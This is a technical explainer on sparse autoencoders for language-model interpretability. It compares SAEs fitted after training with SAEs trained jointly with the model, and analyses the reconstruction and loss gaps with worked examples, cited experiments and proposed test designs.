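# Training Language Models Jointly with Sparse Autoencoders, or Fitting the Autoencoders Afterwards: When the Reconstruction Gap Disappears

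## Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply SAEs mainly to language models. They usually fit the SAE post hoc, which means they run text through a finished model, record its internal activity at one point, and train the SAE on the recordings without changing the model's weights. The SAE's output only approximates the recorded activity, and replacing the original activity with it usually makes the model's predictions worse.

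### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B), and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. The residual stream is the only input to later layers, so everything they receive from earlier layers passes through it.

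Reading such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, where a neuron is a single entry in one of its vectors. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, reported by Anthropic researchers in 2023, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few features are present on any one token. But a single neuron then responds somewhat to every feature whose mixture includes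 it, so its activity no longer indicates one particular feature.

### From an activation to a sparse code and back

If that picture is right, the thing to recover is the list of directions, and an SAE is an attempt to learn it. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, an activation x passes through an encoder, which produces a code z with n entries (n being much larger than d), and then through a decoder, which produces the reconstruction x̂:

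z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

E is an n × d matrix, D is a d × n matrix, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, the matching column of D is that latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Since at most k entries of z are nonzero, x̂ is the offset plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens.

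An older form of sparse autoencoder replaces TopK with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds a penalty to the training loss, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Both forms are designed to keep L0 low, where L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers choose L0 directly when they use TopK, but have to tune λ to reach the L0 they want when they use the L1 penalty. A third type, JumpReLU, zeroes every entry below a threshold learned for that latent and penalises L0 itself.

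A small case shows the steps. Take d = 3, n = 5 and k = 2, set the offset to zero, and let each row of E equal the matching latent's direction, so that a latent's score is the dot product of that direction with x. For the activation x = (3.4, 3.7, 2):

| Latent | Direction | Score | Entry in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
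| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.62 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.52 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The error x − x̂ is (0.4, −0.3, 0), with a squared length of 0.25. This error equals the contribution of latent 3, which TopK discarded.

With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the best code for the same activation sets latent 1 to 4.5, latent 2 to 1.5 and the others to zero. L0 is again 2, but the squared error is 0.75 because the penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. Gao and colleagues cite this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK, which reconstructed activations better than the ReLU form at the same L0 in their tests.

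TopK can choose badly when latents overlap. Suppose the dictionary also held a latent with direction (0, 1, 0). Its score would be 3.7, so TopK would keep it together with latent 1 and drop latent 2. The decoder would then return (3, 7.7, 0), even though the far better code in the table was still available. A trained encoder learns to allow for such overlaps, but it has to do so in one pass, using the same weights for all inputs. A shared encoder can therefore produce a worse code than a separate search for each input would find. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, count this among the separate limits on what SAEs recover.

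### Reconstruction error and loss gap

Reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂ at the point where the SAE is applied. Papers usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. This fraction is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for an SAE that always returns the mean. If the mean is zero, the activation in the example has 0.25 / 29.25, or about 0.9%, of its squared length unexplained.

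The loss gap measures how much worse the model's predictions become when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the model as a chain in which layer i turns the activation xᵢ₋₁ into xᵢ. To measure the gap, one replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and subtracts the original loss from the new one. A gap of 0.1 nats means that p falls by roughly a tenth on a typical token. KL divergence is a related measure that compares the model's whole predicted distribution over next tokens before and after the replacement, and it is zero only when the two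 distributions are identical.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small loss gap. Suppose the example has two possible next tokens, and the later layers compute the log-odds of the right one as four times the activation's component along latent 3's direction. For the original x that component is 0.5, so the log-odds are 2, p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13 nats. The reconstruction has no component in that direction, so its log-odds are 0, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 nats. An error below 1% has therefore raised the loss by 0.57 nats. Another SAE that keeps latents 1 and 3 but drops latent 2 leaves 13.7% unexplained, yet it does not change the loss, because the later layers don't use the part it dropped.

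For small errors a Taylor expansion gives the general rule. Let δ = x̂ − x, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives. Then

loss gap ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

averaged over tokens. Reconstruction error counts ‖δ‖² equally in every direction, whereas g and H weight each direction by its effect on the prediction. An SAE trained only to reconstruct gets no information about either.

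The first term and the gap can both be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that, with 64 active latents, its reconstructions brought the loss 0.20 below that of the untouched model, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. This result comes from one preprint. Even if others reproduce it, a lower loss would not make the SAE a faithful copy, because the patched model would still predict differently from the original, and KL divergence would measure that difference.

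Within one family of SAEs, the two measures move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and loss gap when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. The law broke in some cases when they changed k on an already trained SAE, and at equal squared error their TopK SAEs had a smaller loss gap than other types. The loss gap also depends on where in the model the SAE is trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, namely the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, which are added to it. Unexplained variance was about the same at all three sites, but the loss gap was consistently larger on the residual stream. This is expected, because an error in a sublayer's output affects only one addition to the residual stream, while an error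 in the stream itself affects everything that later layers receive.

Neither number is very informative without L0 and the dictionary's width. As k approaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial. Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce any activation with a single latent by filling the space densely with directions, but would have no structure worth studying.

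### How large the gap is

The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

They measured the damage in compute because the usual score makes SAEs look too good. That score compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros, and the same SAE scored 98.2% on it. Zeroing the residual stream damages the predictions so badly that almost any SAE looks good in comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, an SAE that raised it by 0.18 nats would score 98.2%. The compute figure can make a modest gap in nats look large, because loss falls slowly as compute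 grows. If the reducible part of the loss were proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, a tenfold cut in compute would raise that part by only 12%. The GPT-4 result dates from June 2024 and covers one SAE at one layer.

More recent measurements of the gap on open models are in nats. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 4d latents and k = 64 at the middle layer of nine models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text.

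| Model | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
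| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B leaves the most variance unexplained but has the smallest loss gap. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B leaves less than a hundredth as much variance unexplained, yet its loss gap is larger. Delisle and Tan trace much of this mismatch to massive activations, a few enormous values at certain tokens that stretch the data along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds 99.9% of the variance. The SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, so it explains nearly all of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in the other directions.

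The measures still do not match when the dominant direction is excluded. Pythia-70M has the lowest error outside that direction but the second-largest loss gap. Small differences between rows are not meaningful, because the SAEs are small and the loss gaps come from one SAE per model and a different sample of text from the variance figures. But across the nine models, unexplained variance differs by a factor of 180 and the loss gap by a factor of three, far too much for sampling to explain.

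Some of the gap comes from how the autoencoder is fitted. When Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before encoding and added it back afterwards, Qwen-2.5-7B's gap fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats with the language model unchanged. In the other eight models, the same step removed at most 11% of the gap.

The damage grows quickly when researchers insert SAEs at several layers at once, which they want to do to trace how latents at one layer affect latents at another. Chen and colleagues inserted published SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B. The total loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs and almost 10 with five, which is worse than a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Seven SAEs at a different set of layers gave a loss of 7.83, which suggests that placement matters as well as number.

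Researchers commonly work around this problem by editing the latents they care about and adding the error, x − x̂, back to the resulting reconstruction, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. If they make no edit, the model behaves exactly as before. However, the error contains part of what passes through the layer, and explanations in terms of latents leave that part out.

All these measurements used SAEs trained after the language model. The model's training loss has no term favouring activations that a few dictionary directions can express, so the SAE has to fit whatever activations the model learned. Wider dictionaries reduce the error, but the curves Gao and colleagues fitted level off above zero. Chen and colleagues cite two small projects from 2024 that trained models and SAEs together and obtained a lower loss with the SAEs inserted. Would any gap remain if researchers trained the model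 and its decomposition together from the start?

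## Three explanations of the gap and the tests that separate them

A reconstruction gap can have three causes. The SAE may fit badly, so that a better encoder, objective or optimiser would shrink the gap without changing the model (fitting error). The activations may contain something that no code as sparse as the SAE's can express, although a differently trained model might not have produced it (representation mismatch). Or any model that computes through a sparse code may be less accurate or need more width or compute, however it is trained (sparsity tradeoff).

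All three explanations can hold at once. In an invented example, a dense model (one with no sparse layer inside it) has a loss of 3.00 nats, and a post-hoc SAE raises this to 3.12. The best possible SAE with the same width and L0 would give 3.08, so fitting error accounts for 0.04 nats of the gap, and activations that the code cannot express account for the other 0.08. A second model, trained jointly with its SAE on the same compute, reaches 3.05 with or without the SAE in place. Its loss gap is zero, but the gap alone does not show that it predicts worse than the dense model by 0.05 nats. Joint training has removed 0.03 of the 0.08 nats and turned the remaining 0.05 into a sparsity cost.

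### Fitting error

The L1 penalty causes fitting error even when the SAE has the right dictionary. If a latent's direction has length 1 and the activation is a times that direction, the training loss for a code value z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets each active latent too low by λ/2 and removes the weakest ones, so with λ = 1 the codes in the earlier example fell from 5 and 2 to 4.5 and 1.5. When the active directions are perpendicular, this shrinkage adds λ²/4 to the squared error for each of them.

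Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues removed shrinkage by splitting the encoder in two, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. One part determines which latents are active, and the L1 penalty applies only to this part. The other sets the values of the active latents. On Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, these Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs at the same L0, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

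Shrinkage explained little of that improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The rest has to come from better directions, so the penalty seems to distort what an SAE learns as well as the values it outputs. They ran this check only on the one-layer model, but shrinkage cannot explain the GPT-4 result either, because that SAE used TopK and had no L1 penalty.

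The SAE's one-pass encoder adds an error of its own, since it stands in for a separate search on each input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because it spreads the cost of learning one function over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the price of the shortcut when the dictionary stays fixed:

amortisation gap = average over x of [ J(x, ẑ(x)) − min J(x, z) ]

Here ẑ(x) is the encoder's code, J is the squared error plus any sparsity penalty, and the minimum is taken over all codes of the allowed sparsity. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

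A one-layer encoder never meets that condition in full, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved. Their setting is favourable to the SAE. A true code s has n entries, at most k of them nonzero (with k at least 2), and the activation is exactly x = Ds, with fewer dimensions d than features n. They also assume that d is at least about k log(n/k) and that D roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. Under those conditions, compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantees that a search can find s. The proof supposes that a ReLU encoder can find s as well, and derives a contradiction:

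1. The encoder multiplies x by E, so the scores before the ReLU are Ws, where W = ED. W is an n × n matrix, but everything passes through d dimensions on the way, so its rank (the number of independent columns) is at most d.
2. Let feature i be active alone, with value 1. The encoder must give latent i a score of 1 and every other latent a score of zero or less, which the ReLU then sets to zero. So Wᵢᵢ = 1.
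3. Let features i and j be active together, each with value 1. Because W is linear, latent i now scores Wᵢᵢ + Wᵢⱼ = 1 + Wᵢⱼ. The right answer is still 1, so Wᵢⱼ must be 0.
4. The same holds for every pair, so W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix has rank n, which is larger than d, and this contradicts step 1.

The argument also applies to TopK when k is at least 2. TopK selects entries differently, but the values it keeps are still linear in x, which is enough to produce the same contradiction.

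The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every point of the plane has exactly one code with non-negative entries and at most two active features. Suppose the encoder's rows are the same three directions. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU returns the correct code. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder picks the right latents but halves their values, which leaves 25% of the activation's squared length unexplained. Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the values for pairs, but a single active feature with value 1 then comes out as 2.

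The theorem shows that the gap is above zero, but not that it is large. It covers exact recovery of every sparse code, including the hardest ones. Earlier work, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, had proved that one-layer encoders are correct with high probability on typical codes, provided their weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem also does not apply to encoders that refine their answer over several passes, such as gradient pursuit run with a trained SAE's dictionary.

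Their experiments show roughly how much a better encoder helps. With 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, they gave each method the true dictionary and measured how well its codes correlated with the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and a separate search for each input scored highest. On real activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 with 36 latents active, while one with a hidden layer in its encoder had an error of 0.055 with 31. The better encoder therefore removed about a tenth of the error while using a slightly sparser code. The gain is modest, though both SAEs used the L1 penalty, and these figures measure reconstruction rather than the loss gap.

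Researchers disagree about how strong an encoder should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues relay an argument from Anthropic's 2023 work that a powerful search may find features the language model itself could never read, because the model's own layers also apply one linear step and one nonlinearity. O'Neill and colleagues reply that an activation is the product of many layers, so there is no reason to limit the encoder to what one layer can compute. When they had GPT-4o explain the latents and predict where each would be active, latents from the encoder with a hidden layer scored a median of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. They say this difference still needs an explanation. The dispute matters less for measuring fitting error, where the only question is whether a better code of the same size exists.

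### Representation mismatch

Suppose the fit is now perfect, and 90% of an activation's variance comes from sparse features that the SAE reproduces exactly. The remaining 10% is dense: it is spread evenly across 100 dimensions that all vary on every token, so each dimension holds 0.1% of the total variance. Adding ten latents with fixed, perpendicular directions in this dense part would capture 1% of the total variance and leave 9%. Capturing all of the dense part would require 100 added latents, all active on every token.

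Choosing latents separately for each input does somewhat better. Suppose the dictionary has 200 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of the 100 dimensions, and the code uses the ten with the largest values on each token. If the values are normally distributed, those ten capture a little over 40% of the dense part, leaving 5 to 6% of the total unreconstructed.

A wider dictionary can reduce this kind of error further, sometimes by a lot, but that doesn't show that the activations were sparse. If a million latents point in random directions in the 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector will capture about a fifth of its squared length, and ten chosen one after another will leave roughly a tenth of the dense part, or 1% of the total. The error is then nearly gone, even though the latents represent nothing because their directions were random. The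 reduction is much smaller when the dense part has more dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, ten latents chosen from a million random ones would leave about 80% of the dense part.

Nobody knows how much of a real model's activity is dense. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) assumes sparse features in all its proofs, but describes it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks is sparse.

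Joint training can affect this part of the gap because the reconstruction loss updates the model's weights as well as the SAE's. If no later layer uses the dense part, the model can stop producing it without harming its predictions. If the dense part carries information that could also be represented sparsely, the model can learn to represent it that way. But if the dense part is useful and has no sparse equivalent, suppressing it makes the model's own predictions worse, and the mismatch becomes a loss in performance caused by sparsity.

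### Sparsity cost

In theory, the number of features a network can handle in superposition depends on whether it has to store them or compute them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer can store m sparse features with only about log m neurons. Computing new features from old ones takes far more neurons.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) quantifies this with a simple task. The network receives a set of yes/no features, only a few of which are on, and computes m new features, each the AND of two inputs (for example, "this is Korean" and "this is a question"). Each instance of the task is defined by a list of the pairs to combine, one for each output. If the network's parameters occupy B bits, they can take at most 2ᴮ settings, so one architecture can handle at most 2ᴮ different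 lists. A list of a million different pairs can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, so the parameters need at least about 18.5 million bits. In general, m outputs require at least on the order of m log m bits, whatever the architecture. The paper extends this bound to networks that sometimes make mistakes.

The conversion from bits to neurons assumes square layers, with w neurons in and w out, and a constant number of bits per weight. Computing m features then takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, so w neurons can compute at most about w²/log w features. A network constructed in the same work does the task with about √m log m neurons, close to the limit.

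The constructions by Hänni and colleagues show how a layer can compute far more features than it has neurons. A layer that used one neuron for the AND of each pair of m inputs would need 499,500 neurons when m is 1,000. Instead, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so its ReLU gives a positive value only when at least two inputs in the subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs of a pair gives approximately the AND of that pair. Other active inputs disturb a few of these neurons, but the average stays nearly right as long as few inputs are on at once. The paper's theorem for inputs that are themselves in superposition needs a width of √m, up to logarithmic factors, though its abstract gives m^(2/3). The small errors would grow from layer to layer, so deep versions add layers that reduce them. A deep network of width d can then imitate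 a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

This single-layer result is compatible with the w²/log w limit, although it seems to exceed that limit by producing roughly m²/2 outputs from about √m neurons. The limit depends on the number of possible lists, and "every pair" is a single fixed task, so there is no choice of list to store. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which restates the bounds, stresses that Adler and Shavit's problem, by contrast, includes choosing the instance.

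These results do not prove that a sparse model must predict worse. They show that a model with a separate neuron for every feature would need far more neurons, up to about w²/log w to match w neurons in superposition. But a sparse bottleneck of the SAE type does not remove superposition from the rest of the model, because it writes its code back into the same d dimensions, where the features overlap as before. The theorems also assume that few inputs are on at once. The size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows with v·2ᵛ when v inputs are on, a factor of 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten. A model that computed this way would already have a sparse code, and a wide enough bottleneck could pass that code on with little loss beyond the errors of a one-layer encoder.

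The bounds do suggest that dictionaries may need to be very wide. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from them that models probably face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible. A model that has done so may have many more features than any dictionary contains. For d = 8,192, the size of Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream, d²/log₂ d is about 5.2 million. An encoder with that many latents would need about 42 billion multiplications per token at one layer, while the entire model needs about 70 billion. This estimate is rough because the theorem does not specify the constant and Llama's layers are not square.

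A small L0 also limits how much information the autoencoder can pass on. With 65,536 latents and 64 of them active, the choice of latents carries about 728 bits. If each active value has 8 bits of precision, the values carry another 512, for a total of 1,240 bits per token. An unrestricted activation with 768 entries at the same precision can hold 6,144 bits. The difference matters only if the model uses the extra capacity, which no capacity theorem can establish.

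Researchers have to train a model with sparse bottlenecks to measure how much extra compute sparsity requires. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, estimate that their sparse transformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense one of similar ability, at 1.3 billion parameters. They tested one design with a fixed dictionary, and some of the extra compute may be due to that design, so the minimum that sparsity requires may be lower.

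### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can contribute to the gap at once, so a useful test is one that would give different results for different causes. The table shows what to expect if one cause accounted for nearly all of the gap.

| Test | Fitting error | Representation mismatch | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better inference on a frozen model, at the same L0 | The gap shrinks sharply | The gap hardly moves | The gap hardly moves |
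| Fresh refit on a jointly trained model | The new SAE leaves about as large a gap as on a plain model | The new SAE leaves a much smaller gap | The gap may be small, but the model's own loss is higher |
| Jointly trained model with its SAE in place, against a dense model at equal compute | About equal loss | About equal loss | The sparse model has a higher loss |
| Fitting an SAE where researchers know the true sparse code | A gap remains although an exact code exists | Almost no gap | Almost no gap, since the model has already paid |

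Better inference on a frozen model gives a lower bound on fitting error. If a longer search with the same dictionary closes a third of the gap, at least a third of the gap was fitting error. If it closes none of the gap, a better dictionary still might. We can't measure the fitting error exactly by computing the best possible dictionary, because that problem is intractable in general.

A comparison with a dense model is the only one of the four tests that directly detects performance lost to sparsity, and its result depends on what "equal compute" includes. A fair count includes the encoder and decoder at every training step. Of two models trained on the same number of tokens, one can use several times as much compute as the other if it multiplies every activation by a dictionary of a million latents. A sparse model that trails at equal compute might have matched the dense model if it had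 better-optimised code or a better learning rate, so the measured shortfall is an upper bound on the shortfall that sparsity makes unavoidable.

In models built with a known code, such as the Sparse Transformer, representation mismatch cannot cause reconstruction error. If an SAE with enough latents still leaves an error on such a model, the error comes from the fitting procedure. It is less certain how well a result from these models applies to ordinary ones, because ordinary activations may be harder or easier to fit than ones built to be sparse.

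### The two-by-two design

When researchers train a model and an SAE together and report a small gap, two things have changed at once. The model is different, and so is the way the SAE came about. A fresh refit separates them, and it is most informative as part of a two-by-two comparison:

| | SAE trained alongside the model | Fresh SAE fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | A | B |
| Jointly trained model | C | D |

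B is the usual post-hoc gap, and C is the gap with the jointly trained SAE. For A, the SAE learns throughout the model's training, but researchers block its gradient from reaching the model, so the model's weights develop as they would without the SAE. An SAE from a separately trained model would not work for A, because the two models would not share a set of directions.

B − D measures how much easier the model has become to decompose. D − C measures how much of the low gap depends on keeping the original SAE, and B − A measures how much of that dependence comes from training an SAE for longer. Suppose A is 0.11 nats, B is 0.12 and C is 0.02. If D is 0.03, joint training has changed the model in a way that any new SAE can use. If D is 0.10, most of the improvement depends on pairing the model with its original SAE, which indicates co-adaptation.

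A high D has two possible explanations, and reconstruction error helps to tell them apart. If the jointly trained SAE reproduces the activations closely, then a good sparse code exists and the fresh SAE has failed to find it. This is fitting error, although training may rarely find that kind of code. If the jointly trained SAE reproduces the activations badly but the loss gap is still small, the later layers have probably learned to tolerate its particular errors. A fresh SAE makes different errors, which the later layers have not learned to tolerate.

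The comparison should use error and loss, not whether the fresh SAE finds the same latents. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) stresses that SAEs trained with different random seeds or widths learn materially different features even from identical activations. A mismatch between the original and new latents is therefore evidence of co-adaptation only if it exceeds the mismatch between two fresh SAEs. The SAEs in all four cells should also have the same L0, width and training budget, and each model's own loss should be reported beside its gap.

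### Closing the gap without learning anything

Joint training can achieve good scores in ways that post-hoc fitting cannot, because gradient descent can change the activations as well as the SAE.

The crudest way for the model to lower the reconstruction error is to shrink the activations. If it makes the activations at the measured layer ten times smaller, and the later layers adjust their scale to match, the squared error falls by a factor of 100 while the predictions and the relative error stay the same. Shrinking also lowers an L1 penalty, since smaller activations have smaller codes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues block a similar loophole in SAE training by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one, because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty with tiny codes and long directions. Reporting the fraction of variance unexplained reveals shrunken activations, but the model can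 also lower that fraction by adding a large, easily predicted component, like the massive activations in some ordinary models. The loss gap does not depend on scale, so it is a check on both.

The loss gap can also mislead when information bypasses the measured site. An SAE on one sublayer's output doesn't encode what the residual stream carries past that sublayer. If training pushes the model to simplify that output, the model can shift computation to other sublayers until the output is easy to reconstruct and the SAE's errors barely affect the loss. This can happen even in a model with sparse layers throughout. Mack and colleagues place their bottlenecks only in front of the MLP sublayers, so the residual stream can carry other information past them. Replacing the site's activations with their average shows how much the model still depends on the site. If this barely raises the loss, a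 small gap there means little.

A code with a low L0 can also combine several features in one latent. For example, 20 yes/no features can be grouped into ten pairs. Each pair has three combinations in which at least one feature is on, so 30 latents, one per combination, can replace the original 20, with at most ten active at once. The maximum L0 falls from 20 to ten, but a person reading the code has more latents to learn, and each stands for a more complicated condition. In the extreme case, every distinct input has its own latent. A latent can also merge features through its value, with 1 meaning one thing and 2 another. Researchers can't detect this merging from error or L0, so they have to examine what the latents respond to and whether changing one of them has a single, predictable effect.

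The last way is to let L0 come close to the layer's dimension, d. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that both ordinary and Gated SAEs recover nearly all of the loss once L0 is high enough, since about d independent directions can rebuild any vector in d dimensions. In a plain model, comparing L0 with d is usually enough to detect this. A jointly trained model can cause the same problem at a much lower L0 by confining its activations to fewer dimensions. If the activations of a 768-dimensional layer occupy only 60 dimensions, 64 latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly without any sparse structure, even though L0 is only 8% of d. The right comparison is therefore between L0 and the number of dimensions the activations occupy.

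## Observations of frozen models: how the error scales and what it contains

On GPT-4, the reconstruction error does not seem to fall to zero as the dictionary grows. If it did, nobody would need to retrain the language model, because a larger dictionary would close the reconstruction gap without changing the model.

### A power law with a floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths and sparsities on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving. They then fitted one formula to the fraction of variance unexplained, with n latents of which k are active:

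L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term contains n. The second is a floor, and no dictionary gets below it if the formula holds at every width. For a fixed k, the expression reduces to a power of n plus a constant: 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199 when k is 32, and 2.14 n^(−0.221) + 0.177 when k is 128. These are the values it gives:

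| Latents | Unexplained, k = 32 | Of which constant | Unexplained, k = 128 | Of which constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.419 | 0.199 | 0.336 | 0.177 |
| 1 million | 0.356 | 0.199 | 0.277 | 0.177 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.199 | 0.231 | 0.177 |

In the last row, the constant makes up two-thirds of the error for k = 32 and three-quarters for k = 128. Another sixteenfold increase in width would lower the k = 128 error only from 0.231 to 0.206. It would take about a hundred times as much compute, because the compute per token grows in proportion to n and the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as n^0.65. The last row is a projection, since Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their largest SAE to convergence.

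They had not expected the error to have a floor, because a wide enough dictionary can reproduce anything, but they kept the constant term because the formula fitted substantially worse without it. They conjecture that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured resemble Gaussian noise. To test SAEs on noise, they trained some with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as n^(−0.04) on the noise, against about n^(−0.26) on the activations. At those rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents on GPT-2's activations and 33 million times as many on noise.

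The apparently constant part of the error may therefore be falling slowly. Between 131,000 and 16.8 million latents, the error on a noise-like component would fall by only 18%, so it would look almost flat when added to an error that falls much faster.

The experiment shows that noise could bend the curve in this way, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any. The curve would also bend if wider SAEs trained less well. Gao and colleagues think that SAE optimisation could improve greatly. When they kept each SAE's choice of latents and re-optimised only the latents' values, both the reconstruction and the model's loss improved noticeably.

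### Linear and nonlinear error

A curve of total error cannot separate these explanations, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the error vectors themselves. They used the published Gemma Scope SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each model and discarded each passage's first 200 tokens, which SAEs reconstruct more easily than later ones. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and used the rest to measure R², the share of variance explained.

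One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x

Engels and colleagues report an R² of 70 to 95% across models, layers, widths and values of L0, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. In one simple case, a linear function predicts the squared length of the error exactly. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, and feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. Let a be the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Each feature present contributes sᵢ² to the dot product a·x, so a·x equals the squared length. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would only be approximate. We would therefore expect a high R² if much of the error consisted of sparse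 features that the SAE had not learned.

Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's own loss, did much worse except in the first few layers. The errors of a small SAE predicted those of a larger one well, because wider SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

The other regression predicts the whole error vector with a d × d matrix B:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

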